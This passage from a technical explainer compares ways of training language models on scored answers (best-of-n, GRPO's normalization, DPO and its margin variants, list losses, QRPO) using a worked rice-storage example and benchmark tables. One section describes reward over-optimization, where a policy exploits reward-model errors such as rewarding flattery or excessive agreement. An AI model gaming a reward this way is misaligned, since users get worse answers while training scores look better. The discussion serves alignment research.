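Suppose the four rice answers are the only possible ones, and the reference model gives each a 25% chance. A second prompt also has four equally likely answers, but their rewards are closer together.

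| Rewards | $\beta$ | Best answer | Each middle answer | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 4, 1 | 1 | 57% | 21% | 1% |
| 3.0, 2.8, 2.8, 2.2 | 1 | 32% | 27% | 15% |
| 5, 4, 4, 1 | 0.5 | 79% | 11% | 0.03% |

Preference strength survives this step. The policy changes a lot on the rice prompt and only a little on the other one.

Adding 10 to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor as the other terms. But doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so rewards of 10, 8, 8 and 2 with $\beta = 1$ would give the last row of the table. A developer who stretches a 1-to-5 scale to 0-to-100 has to multiply $\beta$ by 25 to keep the same balance.

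When $\beta$ is small, even a modest gap in score changes the odds greatly. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of A over B by about 22,000. Real training usually stops well short of the exact solution, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its final size.

### Picking the best of several answers

When a developer keeps only the highest-scoring of $n$ answers (best-of-n sampling), a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 4. If there are no ties, the reward model scores the chosen answer above a new answer from the same model with probability $n/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to score highest. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives this result and the KL divergence from the original model, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For four samples, the win rate is 80% and the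 divergence is 0.64 on every prompt. With $\beta = 1$, the exact solution in the table has a divergence of 0.36 on the rice prompt and 0.04 on the other.

Whether this uniform treatment is a fault depends on the goal. The same paper finds that no policy with the same divergence can have a win rate even one percentage point higher than best-of-n's. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also finds best-of-n essentially optimal for win rate, but suboptimal for average reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes the size of the scores matter again by choosing among the $n$ answers at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n.

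Developers can also fine-tune the model on answers selected by score, a method known as rejection sampling. Lambert describes two ways to select them. The first takes the best answer to each prompt, which depends only on the order of the scores. The second takes the highest-scoring answers across all prompts, so it also depends on each prompt's constant. In his example with five prompts, the second method picks two answers to one prompt and none to another. That choice may be arbitrary if the scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero point can differ between prompts.

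### Dividing by the group's spread

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, updates the policy by comparing several of its answers to the same prompt. It turns each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Subtracting the mean is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt makes no difference, but dividing by the standard deviation is not, because it removes information about how far apart the rewards were. The rice rewards have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and those for the second prompt have a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3, yet both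 sets become 1, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67.

The update therefore pushes as hard against an answer that could give someone food poisoning as against one that is slightly worse than its neighbors. Gaps within a group keep their proportions, so A is still four times as far from D as from B, but gaps from different prompts are no longer measured in the same unit. In Whitfill and Slocum's medical example, if each group contains one better and one worse answer, even a perfect reward model's rewards become 1 and −1 on all three prompts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, the division always leaves only the sign of the difference.

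The division also changes the balance between the rewards and the penalty, which GRPO normally adds to the loss separately. Dividing the rewards by 1.5 has the same effect on this balance as multiplying $\beta$ by 1.5, and dividing them by 0.3 the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 0.3. The penalty is effectively weakest on prompts where the answers' scores differ least.

A variant called Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean. The rice advantages are then 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5, and those for the second prompt are a fifth as large. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as REINFORCE leave-one-out, an older method that compares each answer with the average of the others.

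### Training with and without the division

The division has a better justification when rewards are 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If a share $p$ of the answers is right, their rewards have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO weights a small improvement by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 7 at 2%. Lambert warns that dropping the division gives less weight to problems the model rarely solves, which may be the ones it can learn most from.

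For graded rewards, a small spread often means that the answers are about equally good and their differences are noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. On the rice prompt, where the real spread is 1.5, noise accounts for about 4% of the variance. On a prompt with four equally good answers, noise accounts for all of the variance, yet dividing by the spread gives both prompts the same total weight.

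*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument and tests it by training Llama 3.1 8B with a Bradley-Terry reward. Removing the division raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark scored by a judge model, from 48.7% to 52.6%. It also raised the score on creative writing prompts from another benchmark from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges overlap slightly. When training also rewarded diversity, removing the division produced a similar gain on AlpacaEval but lowered the creative writing score by 0.9 points. The division made little difference in mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, also found training more stable without the division when rewards were highly concentrated.

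Forecasting offers a cleaner test because the size of the reward has a precise meaning there. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group contains forecasts of 80% and 100%, penalized by squared error. If the event happens, the 100% forecast does better by 0.04. If it doesn't, the 80% forecast does better by 0.36, so the 80% forecast is better on average. After the division, both differences have the same size. The 100% forecast still does better in 80% of cases, so the policy learns to make overconfident forecasts.

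*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made predictions overconfident, while the version without the division stayed calibrated. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events under two such scoring rules. Under both rules, the division made the probabilities steadily worse, but the model's top choice was correct about as often with the division as without it, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

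Removing the division isn't always safe. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Average accuracy was 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it, but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76.3% to 0%. The paper's own method, which standardizes each reward separately before combining them, reached 32.8% and 80.7%. So training with several rewards needs some way to keep one from outweighing another, though it needn't be a division of their sum. Removing the division also changes the average size of the updates, so the learning rate may need retuning.

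### Scores bunched at the end of the scale

As a policy improves, more of its answers reach the top of a bounded scale. Suppose a judge model gives four good answers average scores of 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.8. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the last answer gets a stronger push than the dangerous rice answer got. If the 0.1 difference is noise, the whole update from these four answers is too.

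*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of underlying noise, the minimum error of the normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples this minimum. The standardized advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, so a developer can't detect the problem from them. The developer has to log the standard deviation of each group's rewards before the division and compare it with the noise, which can be estimated, for instance, by having the judge score the same answers twice.

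*QUEST* (2026), a project on training research agents, reports rewards bunching at both ends of the scale. The judge first rated each criterion for a report as 0, 0.5 or 1, and about half of the total scores came out close to 1. The team then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger teacher model. The trained model lost nearly every time at first, which pushed almost all rewards to 0, so comparisons help only if the trained model is able to win some of them.

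### Rewards from comparisons within a group

*ArenaRL* (2026) avoids bunched scores by having a judge run a tournament among the policy's own answers and rewarding each answer by its rank. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a similar idea with single-answer rewards in chat training. They trained reward models on HelpSteer3 and used them to train the same Llama 3.1 8B policy with GRPO. The table shows scores on two chat benchmarks for policies that reason before answering. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 27.4 and 46.6.

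| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, 3B reward model | WildBench, 3B reward model | AlpacaEval 2, 8B reward model | WildBench, 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer reward model | 30.5 | 48.7 | 33.2 | 49.8 |
| Judge's probability of preferring the answer to one reference answer | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Number of wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| Number of wins against fixed anchor answers | 35.8 | 56.8 | 39.4 | 58.1 |

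Comparing the first row with the last two isn't quite fair to the single-answer model, because the judge in those two rows had also learned from written reasons. Counting wins clearly helped, since the second and third rows use the same kind of judge. But it also gave each answer several opponents instead of one, and averaging over more verdicts reduces noise whatever the reward's format.

The paper claims that win counts also reflect how much better one answer is than another. This is doubtful when the judge is consistent, because the counts for four answers are then always 3, 2, 1 and 0. Comparing each answer with fixed anchors can work better. If three answers beat seven, six and two of eight anchors, the first is probably closer in quality to the second than to the third. But GRPO then divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, so scores for different prompts no longer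 share a common unit.

Comparisons require more judgments here too. For 16 answers, the judge has to make 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 128 to compare each answer with eight anchors, instead of giving 16 scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends single-answer rewards for most online reinforcement learning because they are more efficient, and comparisons where absolute scores are unreliable.

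The advantage of comparisons was less clear in *Writing-Zero* (2025). A base model trained with a pairwise judge scored 3.84 on the team's writing test, 1.01 points more than one trained with a single-answer reward. For a model that had already learned from writing examples, the advantage was only 0.24 points. In direct comparisons, the pairwise-trained version of that model won 28 times, tied 120 times and lost 18 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The pairwise and single-answer set-ups also used different reinforcement learning algorithms.

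### Where the reward model is wrong

When an objective uses the size of a reward, larger errors in the reward have larger effects. Suppose the rice prompt has a fifth possible answer, E, which is nonsense but gets a reward of 10 by mistake. The reference model gives E a probability of 0.1%. With $\beta = 1$, the exact solution raises that to about 25%. Best-of-four can choose E only when it is among the four samples, which happens about 0.4% of the time. GRPO's division limits E's advantage in a group of four to 1.73, but training can raise E's probability again each time E is sampled.

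*Pref-GRPO* (2025) offers some evidence that discarding the size of a score can help, although it concerns image generation. Training directly on a reward model's scores made the images drift towards a dark style. Converting the same scores into win rates within each group made the drift much weaker, so a better reward model can't explain the improvement.

When a policy is over-optimized, its training reward keeps rising while independent judgments of its answers stall or fall. Anthropic's researchers tested for this with their early assistant by splitting the preference data in half, training a reward model on each half, and using only one of them to train the policy. According to Lambert, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. This test can miss errors that both reward models share, such as scoring flattery too highly, so people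 still need to read some of the answers. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and excessive agreement with the user among the symptoms of over-optimization.

Best-of-n gives a rough measure of the problem before any training. By the reward model's ranking, the best of 64 answers should beat a newly sampled one 98.5% of the time, but in the *WebGPT* experiments people preferred it only 68% of the time. Some of that shortfall is disagreement among raters, and the rest is error that reinforcement learning can exploit. A larger $\beta$ reduces the damage but slows training. Lambert also mentions combining several reward models, which helps to the extent that they make different mistakes.

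## Training the conversational model directly on scored answers

Reinforcement learning needs a reward model and a policy that keeps generating new answers during training. A developer who already has scored answers can skip both and use the scores directly in the policy's loss. Training then works like ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, which takes less compute and is easier to debug.

### Imitating the better answers

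The simplest method is to keep every answer that scores at or above a threshold and fine-tune the model to produce those answers. With a threshold of 4, this method keeps answers A, B and C to the rice prompt and discards D. The model learns to imitate the three remaining answers equally, even though A scored higher than the other two.

Learning to write A does teach the model a little about D's mistake, because it makes the right storage time more probable at that point in the sentence and every alternative, including "a month", less probable. But this would have happened even if nobody had scored D, so the method makes no use of the rater's discovery of a dangerous error. A fixed threshold also removes every prompt on which no answer reached a 4, and those are probably the prompts where the model most needs help.

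Weighting keeps all four answers. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. If the weights are the scores themselves and these are the only possible answers, the loss is smallest when the policy gives A 36%, B and C 29% each, and D 7%. The model therefore practices D too, only less often.

Weights of $e^{s_i/\beta}$, where $s_i$ is the score, work better. With $\beta = 1$, the four answers get 57%, 21%, 21% and 1% of the weight. This is the exact solution of the regularized objective in the previous section, provided the answers are a fair sample from the reference model. But adding one point to every score for a prompt multiplies that prompt's weights by 2.7, so easy prompts, whose answers score higher, dominate training unless the developer divides each prompt's weights by their sum.

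A negative weight would lower D's probability directly. Subtracting 3 from each score gives weights of 2, 1, 1 and −2. But the loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as D's probability approaches zero. Training can then mostly make one bad answer ever less likely.

Imitation also moves the model's answers towards the quality of the training data, whether that is better or worse than the model's own. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only the better answer from each pair. On Magpie-Air, a dataset written by a stronger model, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 23.0%. On UltraFeedback, whose answers are worse than the model's own, it lowered the rate to 9.8%. DPO reached 47.7% and 39.4% on the same datasets, although the team also let DPO train on answers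 sampled from the model itself. In coding, fine-tuning on correct programs alone lowered the share of tests passed on LeetCode problems from 20.9% to 18.8%.

### How DPO removes the reward model

To learn from D as well as from A, a loss needs to connect scores to the policy's probabilities. The exact solution from the previous section does that. Taking its logarithm and solving for the reward gives

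$$r(x,y) = \beta \log h^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad h^*(x,y) = \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term measures how much more likely the best policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The second depends only on the prompt. For the rice answers with $\beta = 1$, the prompt term is 4.18. Subtracting it from each score leaves a first term of 0.82 for A, which scored 5, −0.18 for B and C, which scored 4, and −3.18 for D, which scored 1. The best policy makes B and C slightly less likely than the reference model does, even though they scored well, because A scored higher.

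Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ directly for a real model, since it adds up over every possible answer. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt, however, it cancels. DPO exploits this. Write

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

for the policy's *implicit reward*, and let $d$ be the implicit reward of the better answer minus that of the worse one. Putting $d$ into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a reward model's difference gives the DPO loss, $-\log \sigma(d)$. Training needs the two answers, the label, and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to each answer.

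Once the prompt term cancels, the loss controls only the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. Implicit rewards of 0.82 for A and −3.18 for D give the correct difference of 4, but so do −2 and −6. At those lower values, A has only 14% of its original probability and D has 0.2%. The lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset, which nobody has judged. Matrenok and colleagues describe this as a common problem with losses that use only relative rewards, which often lower the probabilities of both answers in a pair.

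### Pairs with a preference strength

Three variants of DPO use the score difference $m$, which is 1 for A over B and 4 for A over D:

$$L_{\text{offset}} = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-d), \qquad p = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

$$L_{\text{squared}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d - m)^2$$

The offset loss is the reward model's margin loss computed with the policy's implicit rewards. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), usually shortened to ODPO. Kim, Seo and colleagues proposed the soft-target loss in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024), or MMPO, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly the target probability approaches 1 as the difference in quality grows. REBEL (2024) uses the squared error.

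Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so $d = 0$ for every pair. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient at this point for three of the rice pairs, with $\gamma = 1$.

| Loss | A and D | A and B | B and C | Final $d$ for A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | unused | no limit |
| Offset | 0.98 | 0.73 | unused | no limit |
| Soft target | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0 | 4 |
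| Squared error | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The soft-target loss and the squared error have the same target for $d$, despite their different forms. The gradient of the soft-target loss is zero when $\sigma(d) = \sigma(\gamma m)$, which means $d = \gamma m$. With $\gamma = 1$, both losses are minimized by a difference of 4 between A and D, 1 between A and B, and 0 between B and C, so the model can learn from the tie under either loss. As with reward models, the squared error is more sensitive to a mistyped score.

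The size of the target also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 4 in implicit reward is a difference of 40 in the log-ratios. That averages 0.2 per word over a 200-word answer, which is achievable, but 4 per word over a ten-word answer, which would severely distort the model's normal probabilities. It is worth checking this before using raw 1-to-5 scores in a squared-error loss, and probably scaling the scores down.

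#### Soft targets on AI ratings and Reddit votes

Kim and colleagues tested MMPO on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. UltraFeedback supplied pairs of answers that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 10. SHP supplied replies to Reddit posts, which the team scored by their net upvotes from human users. The table shows scores on MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn chat questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10.

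| Model and data | Before | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains are too small to mean much on GPT-4's ratings but large on the Reddit votes, where DPO made the bigger model worse. This makes sense because DPO treats a reply that is a few votes ahead as the certain winner, when the lead may only reflect who happened to see the thread.

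Kim and colleagues also made the Reddit data hard for DPO by sampling pairs evenly across all score differences, so that they could test the methods on varied margins. Earlier work on SHP had found that training only on pairs with large score differences gives better models. The comparison omits an obvious, simple alternative, which is DPO with the close pairs removed. If that worked as well as training on the scores directly, a developer would need the scores only to filter the pairs.

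When the team used the trained policies as reward models, MMPO's average accuracy on RewardBench was 2.9 points higher than DPO's for the smaller model and 2.6 points higher for the larger one. The paper mentions one category in which MMPO didn't win, but its results show two. The more important one is safety, where the larger model scored 73.7% with DPO and 71.1% with MMPO.

Training the larger model on UltraFeedback with IPO, an older squared-error loss that gives every pair the same target, lowered its MT-bench score to 6.50. So a finite target alone does not explain MMPO's results.

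#### Squared error on score differences

REBEL uses the size of a score most directly, but the evidence for it is disappointing. Matrenok and colleagues compared it with DPO using rewards from one reward model, ArmoRM. They trained REBEL on the difference between two answers' rewards, and DPO only on which answer had the higher reward. Across four combinations of model and chat dataset, REBEL never clearly beat DPO and once finished seven points behind. On LeetCode, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, DPO reached 30.2% and REBEL 26.1%. However, REBEL is meant to run in several rounds with new answers each time, and this comparison used a single round with a fixed reference model.

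Whitfill and Slocum point out that ODPO and REBEL both took their preference strengths from reward models trained on plain choices, so the "strength" is a Bradley-Terry estimate of how consistently people choose. Their cardinal DPO uses REBEL's loss but replaces $m$ with the amount a person would pay for the improvement. In a small test with real raters, cardinal DPO picked the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO.

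All three variants need two scored answers to the same prompt, or a graded comparison with a number for each level. They also share DPO's weakness that the probabilities of both answers can fall, since the target only constrains the difference.

### Whole lists of scored answers

When a prompt has several scored answers, a developer can apply a pairwise loss to every pair. A list also shows where each answer ranks among the others, information that search engines have long used. In *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a team at Google applied ranking losses from search to language models.

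Their preferred version, LiPO-λ, adds up the DPO loss over all pairs with a winner and multiplies each by a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the label of answer $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\tau_i$ is the answer's current rank by the policy's implicit reward. The first factor is large when the two labels are far apart. The second is large when one of the two answers is near the top of the ranking, because mistakes there matter most to someone who sees only the first few search results.

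The rice scores become 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the policy ranks the answers A, B, C, D, the pair A and D gets a weight of 0.82, A and B gets 0.17, and C and D gets only 0.07 because both are at the bottom. If the policy instead ranks them D, B, C, A, the weight for C and D rises to 0.49, so training concentrates on moving D away from the top. Like the scaled loss for reward models, LiPO-λ doesn't set a target for how far apart two answers should end up.

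#### Targets from a softmax of the scores

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss called InfoNCA, which treats the list as a set of shares. It turns the scores into target shares with a softmax, turns the implicit rewards into shares in the same way, and trains the second set to match the first:

$$L = -\sum_i t_i \log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r(y_j)}}, \qquad t_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\alpha}}$$

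At a temperature $\alpha$ of 1, the rice scores give targets of 0.57, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.01. If a policy matches these targets, its implicit rewards differ by 4 between A and D and by 1 between A and B, so this loss also has the same solution as the squared error. A higher temperature brings the targets closer together. At $\alpha = 4$, they are 0.34, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.13. The prompt term cancels here as well, because adding a constant to every implicit reward leaves the shares unchanged.

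#### Results from small models

The experiments in *LiPO* are now mainly of historical interest. The policy was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. It generated eight answers to each prompt, and a larger T5 model compared them in pairs. Each answer's label was its average probability of winning these comparisons. The table shows how often a PaLM 2 judge preferred the trained model's output to the dataset's own text on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness conversations. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

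| Loss | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on single answers | 39.9% | 22.0% |
| Softmax loss | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Likelihood of the whole ranking | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

LiPO-λ outperforms DPO by a small margin. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, its lead was 1.4 points on summaries, about the same as before, but shrank to 1.0 point on conversations. The difference was larger when people judged the answers. They chose the LiPO-λ summary as the best of three 40% of the time, the DPO summary 19% and the ranking-likelihood summary 16%. For conversations, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%.

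Liu and colleagues also tested the losses on human rankings without scores, and LiPO-λ won 27.1% of the time and DPO 25.5%. The test used only 155 prompts, so the gap between them is two or three answers.

The softmax loss did badly, but this was not a fair test of InfoNCA's targets, because Liu and colleagues divided each label by the sum of the labels instead of taking a softmax. In a list of eight, the average winning probabilities add up to 4, so even an answer that beats all seven others gets a target share of about 23%. The loss therefore trained the model to give the answers nearly equal shares. Liu and colleagues explain the result by saying that a softmax loss suits lists with one clear positive, such as a clicked search result. That may also be true, but steeper targets would have been easy to try.

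A list loss needs several answers per prompt, all scored by the same rater or judge, because one score from a more lenient rater would distort every pair that includes that answer. The labeling in *LiPO* also took a lot of compute, because the larger T5 model compared every pair of answers in each list.

### Rankings without scores

If a list helps mainly because it has more answers, a ranking should do nearly as well as scores. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) developed Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, which uses only the order of the answers. The rater sees a set of answers and picks the best one or ranks the best few.

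The method needs a formula for how people choose from a set. One option extends Bradley-Terry, so that the probability of choosing A from the four rice answers is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)} + e^{\hat r(C)} + e^{\hat r(D)}}.$$

For a top-two choice, a second factor gives the probability of picking the runner-up from the remaining three. Before training, each answer has a 25% share, so choosing A lowers the shares of B, C and D equally, with no extra reduction for the dangerous answer.

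The other option, the Mallows-RMJ model, depends only on positions. It assumes that a rater picks the better of two answers with a fixed probability, however large the difference between them. The resulting loss, after some smoothing, is

$$L = -\log \phi(x) \sum_{i \neq w} \sigma\big(\hat r(y_i) - \hat r(y_w)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $\phi(x)$, between 0 and 1, is low for prompts on which preferences are consistent. The sum is roughly the number of answers that the policy wrongly places above the chosen one.

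The gradient of this loss is largest when two implicit rewards are close, at 0.25 for a difference of 0 (leaving aside $\phi$). If the policy has a pair in the wrong order by 6, the gradient is about 0.002, where DPO's would be almost 1. The loss therefore limits the damage from mislabeled pairs, but it also does little to correct real errors that the policy is confident about. Tang and Feng suggest that robustness to noise may explain the model's good results.

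The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on prompts from UltraFeedback. It wrote several answers to each prompt, and a Skywork reward model ranked them. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length correction, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged both benchmarks.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
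|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Extended Bradley-Terry, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Extended Bradley-Terry, top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

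The paper reports that its best method beats the strongest competitor, IPO, by 4.0 points with length control and 19.5 points without. DPO is not counted as a competitor because Tang and Feng treat it as a special case of their own framework. The lead over DPO is 0.7 points with length control and 12.8 without. Much of the raw improvement therefore probably comes from longer answers. SimPO, a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the length of an answer and uses no reference model, did best on the length-controlled measure, with 44.2%.

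Training on plain pairs with the Mallows-RMJ loss also produced most of the gain on Arena-Hard, so the choice of loss mattered more than the ranking. Longer rankings didn't help. Ordering the top three or four of five answers gave slightly lower raw win rates than ordering the top two, though the differences were within the margin of error, so full rankings may not be worth paying people to produce. Increasing the set from two answers to five lengthened training from about 2.3 to 3.5 hours.

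Results were mixed for other starting models. For Gemma-2-9B, DPO kept the higher length-controlled rate, 58.0% against 55.6% for the top-two method. For Mistral-7B, the top-two method had the highest length-controlled rate at 29.6%, ahead of SimPO at 26.3% and DPO at 23.3%, but SimPO led on Arena-Hard.

Training on all the pairs in a ranking can hurt performance. DPO on all pairs implied by the top two scored eight length-controlled points lower than ordinary DPO, although using every pair in the list helped in the *LiPO* experiments.

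The reward model scored every answer in these experiments, but the method discarded the scores and used only the rankings. The comparison included no version that used the scores, so the results show that rankings can work well but leave open whether using the scores would have helped.

### One scored answer at a time

Many datasets have a single scored answer per prompt, such as those collected through a rating button under a chatbot's reply. With no second answer to subtract, the prompt term stays in the equation, so the target for an answer's implicit reward is $r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$.

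Leaving the term out is a serious mistake. In the *LiPO* experiments, the squared error on single answers omitted it and came last. The labels averaged 0.5 and $\beta$ was 0.05, so the target log-ratio for a typical answer was 10, which would make the answer about 22,000 times as likely as before. A policy can't do that for its typical answers, because probabilities must sum to 1.

Two earlier methods handled the term differently. DRO trains a second model alongside the policy to predict it, which loses much of the simplicity of direct training. KTO drops the term and learns from answers labeled "desirable" or "undesirable", using a formula based on how people weigh gains and losses. In Tang and Feng's tests with Llama, KTO had a length-controlled win rate of 32.6%, compared with 41.2% for DPO.

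A developer could also estimate the term, since $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers. But rare answers with very high rewards dominate this average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate requires more than $10^{40}$ sampled answers per prompt.

A 1-to-5 scale causes much less trouble, because no answer can score above 5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the rice scores give a prompt term of 4.86, and halving the share of 5s would lower it by only 0.07. The estimate can still be much too low if a small sample contains no 5s. If the developer had drawn B, C and D but not A, the estimate would have been 3.96.

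#### Replacing the reward with a quantile

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) makes the term computable by changing the reward. It scores several answers from the reference model and replaces an answer's reward with its quantile $q$, the share of those answers that score no higher. An answer that beats or equals 90% of them gets 0.9. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the original rewards looked like. The average of $e^{q/\beta}$ is then a simple integral, and the loss becomes

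$$L = \big(q - \beta \log Z_q - \hat r(y)\big)^2, \qquad Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

The term $\beta \log Z_q$ is the same for all prompts and acts as a threshold. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.77, so training raises the probability of answers in the top 23% of what the reference model produces and lowers the probability of the rest. At $\beta = 0.01$, training raises the probability of only the top 5%.

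This formula doesn't work for a scale with few levels, because tied scores keep the quantiles from being evenly spread. In the rice example, A's quantile is 1, B's and C's are 0.75, and D's is 0.25. At $\beta = 0.1$, the continuous formula would set A's target probability at ten times its original 25%, which is impossible. For scales with fewer than ten values, the paper gives a version that accounts for how often each value occurs. In this example, that version sets the threshold at 0.88 and A's target probability at 86%.

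Converting scores to quantiles also loses their original spacing. A is 1 point above B and 4 above D, but in quantiles the differences are 0.25 and 0.75. The other prompt from the previous section, with rewards of 3.0, 2.8, 2.8 and 2.2, has the same four quantiles, so the difference between the two prompts disappears, as it does under GRPO's division. The best of four answers gets a quantile of 1 even if all four are terrible.

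QRPO takes absolute rewards as input, but its loss uses their quantiles, which don't preserve the gaps between rewards. The paper's description of QRPO as a way to learn from absolute rewards is therefore true only of the input. A developer can reshape the quantiles, for example into a bell curve, and still compute the prompt term. But the same reshaping applies to every prompt, so it can't restore the original gaps.

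#### How QRPO compared with the pairwise losses

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and selected the best on validation data. The first four columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last shows the share of tests passed on LeetCode.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
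|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every comparison and needs no pairs, so this is a strong result for data with one score per prompt. It is weaker evidence that fine-grained scores help. For the selected Magpie-Air models, the team estimated each quantile from a single reference answer, so every label was either 0 or 1. For UltraFeedback they used three reference answers, which allows four values. Squared error fits the average, so rough labels can even out over many similar examples, but the individual labels were no more detailed than a rater's score. Using more reference answers helped when the model trained on its own outputs but made little difference when the data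 came from a stronger model.

The paper also finds less length bias in QRPO and REBEL than in DPO and SimPO, based on tests with the Llama model on Magpie-Air, where the implicit rewards of QRPO and REBEL showed no clear trend with length. Still, QRPO's raw win rate with Llama and UltraFeedback was 65.6%, nearly 16 points above its length-controlled rate, so that model's answers were probably much longer than necessary.

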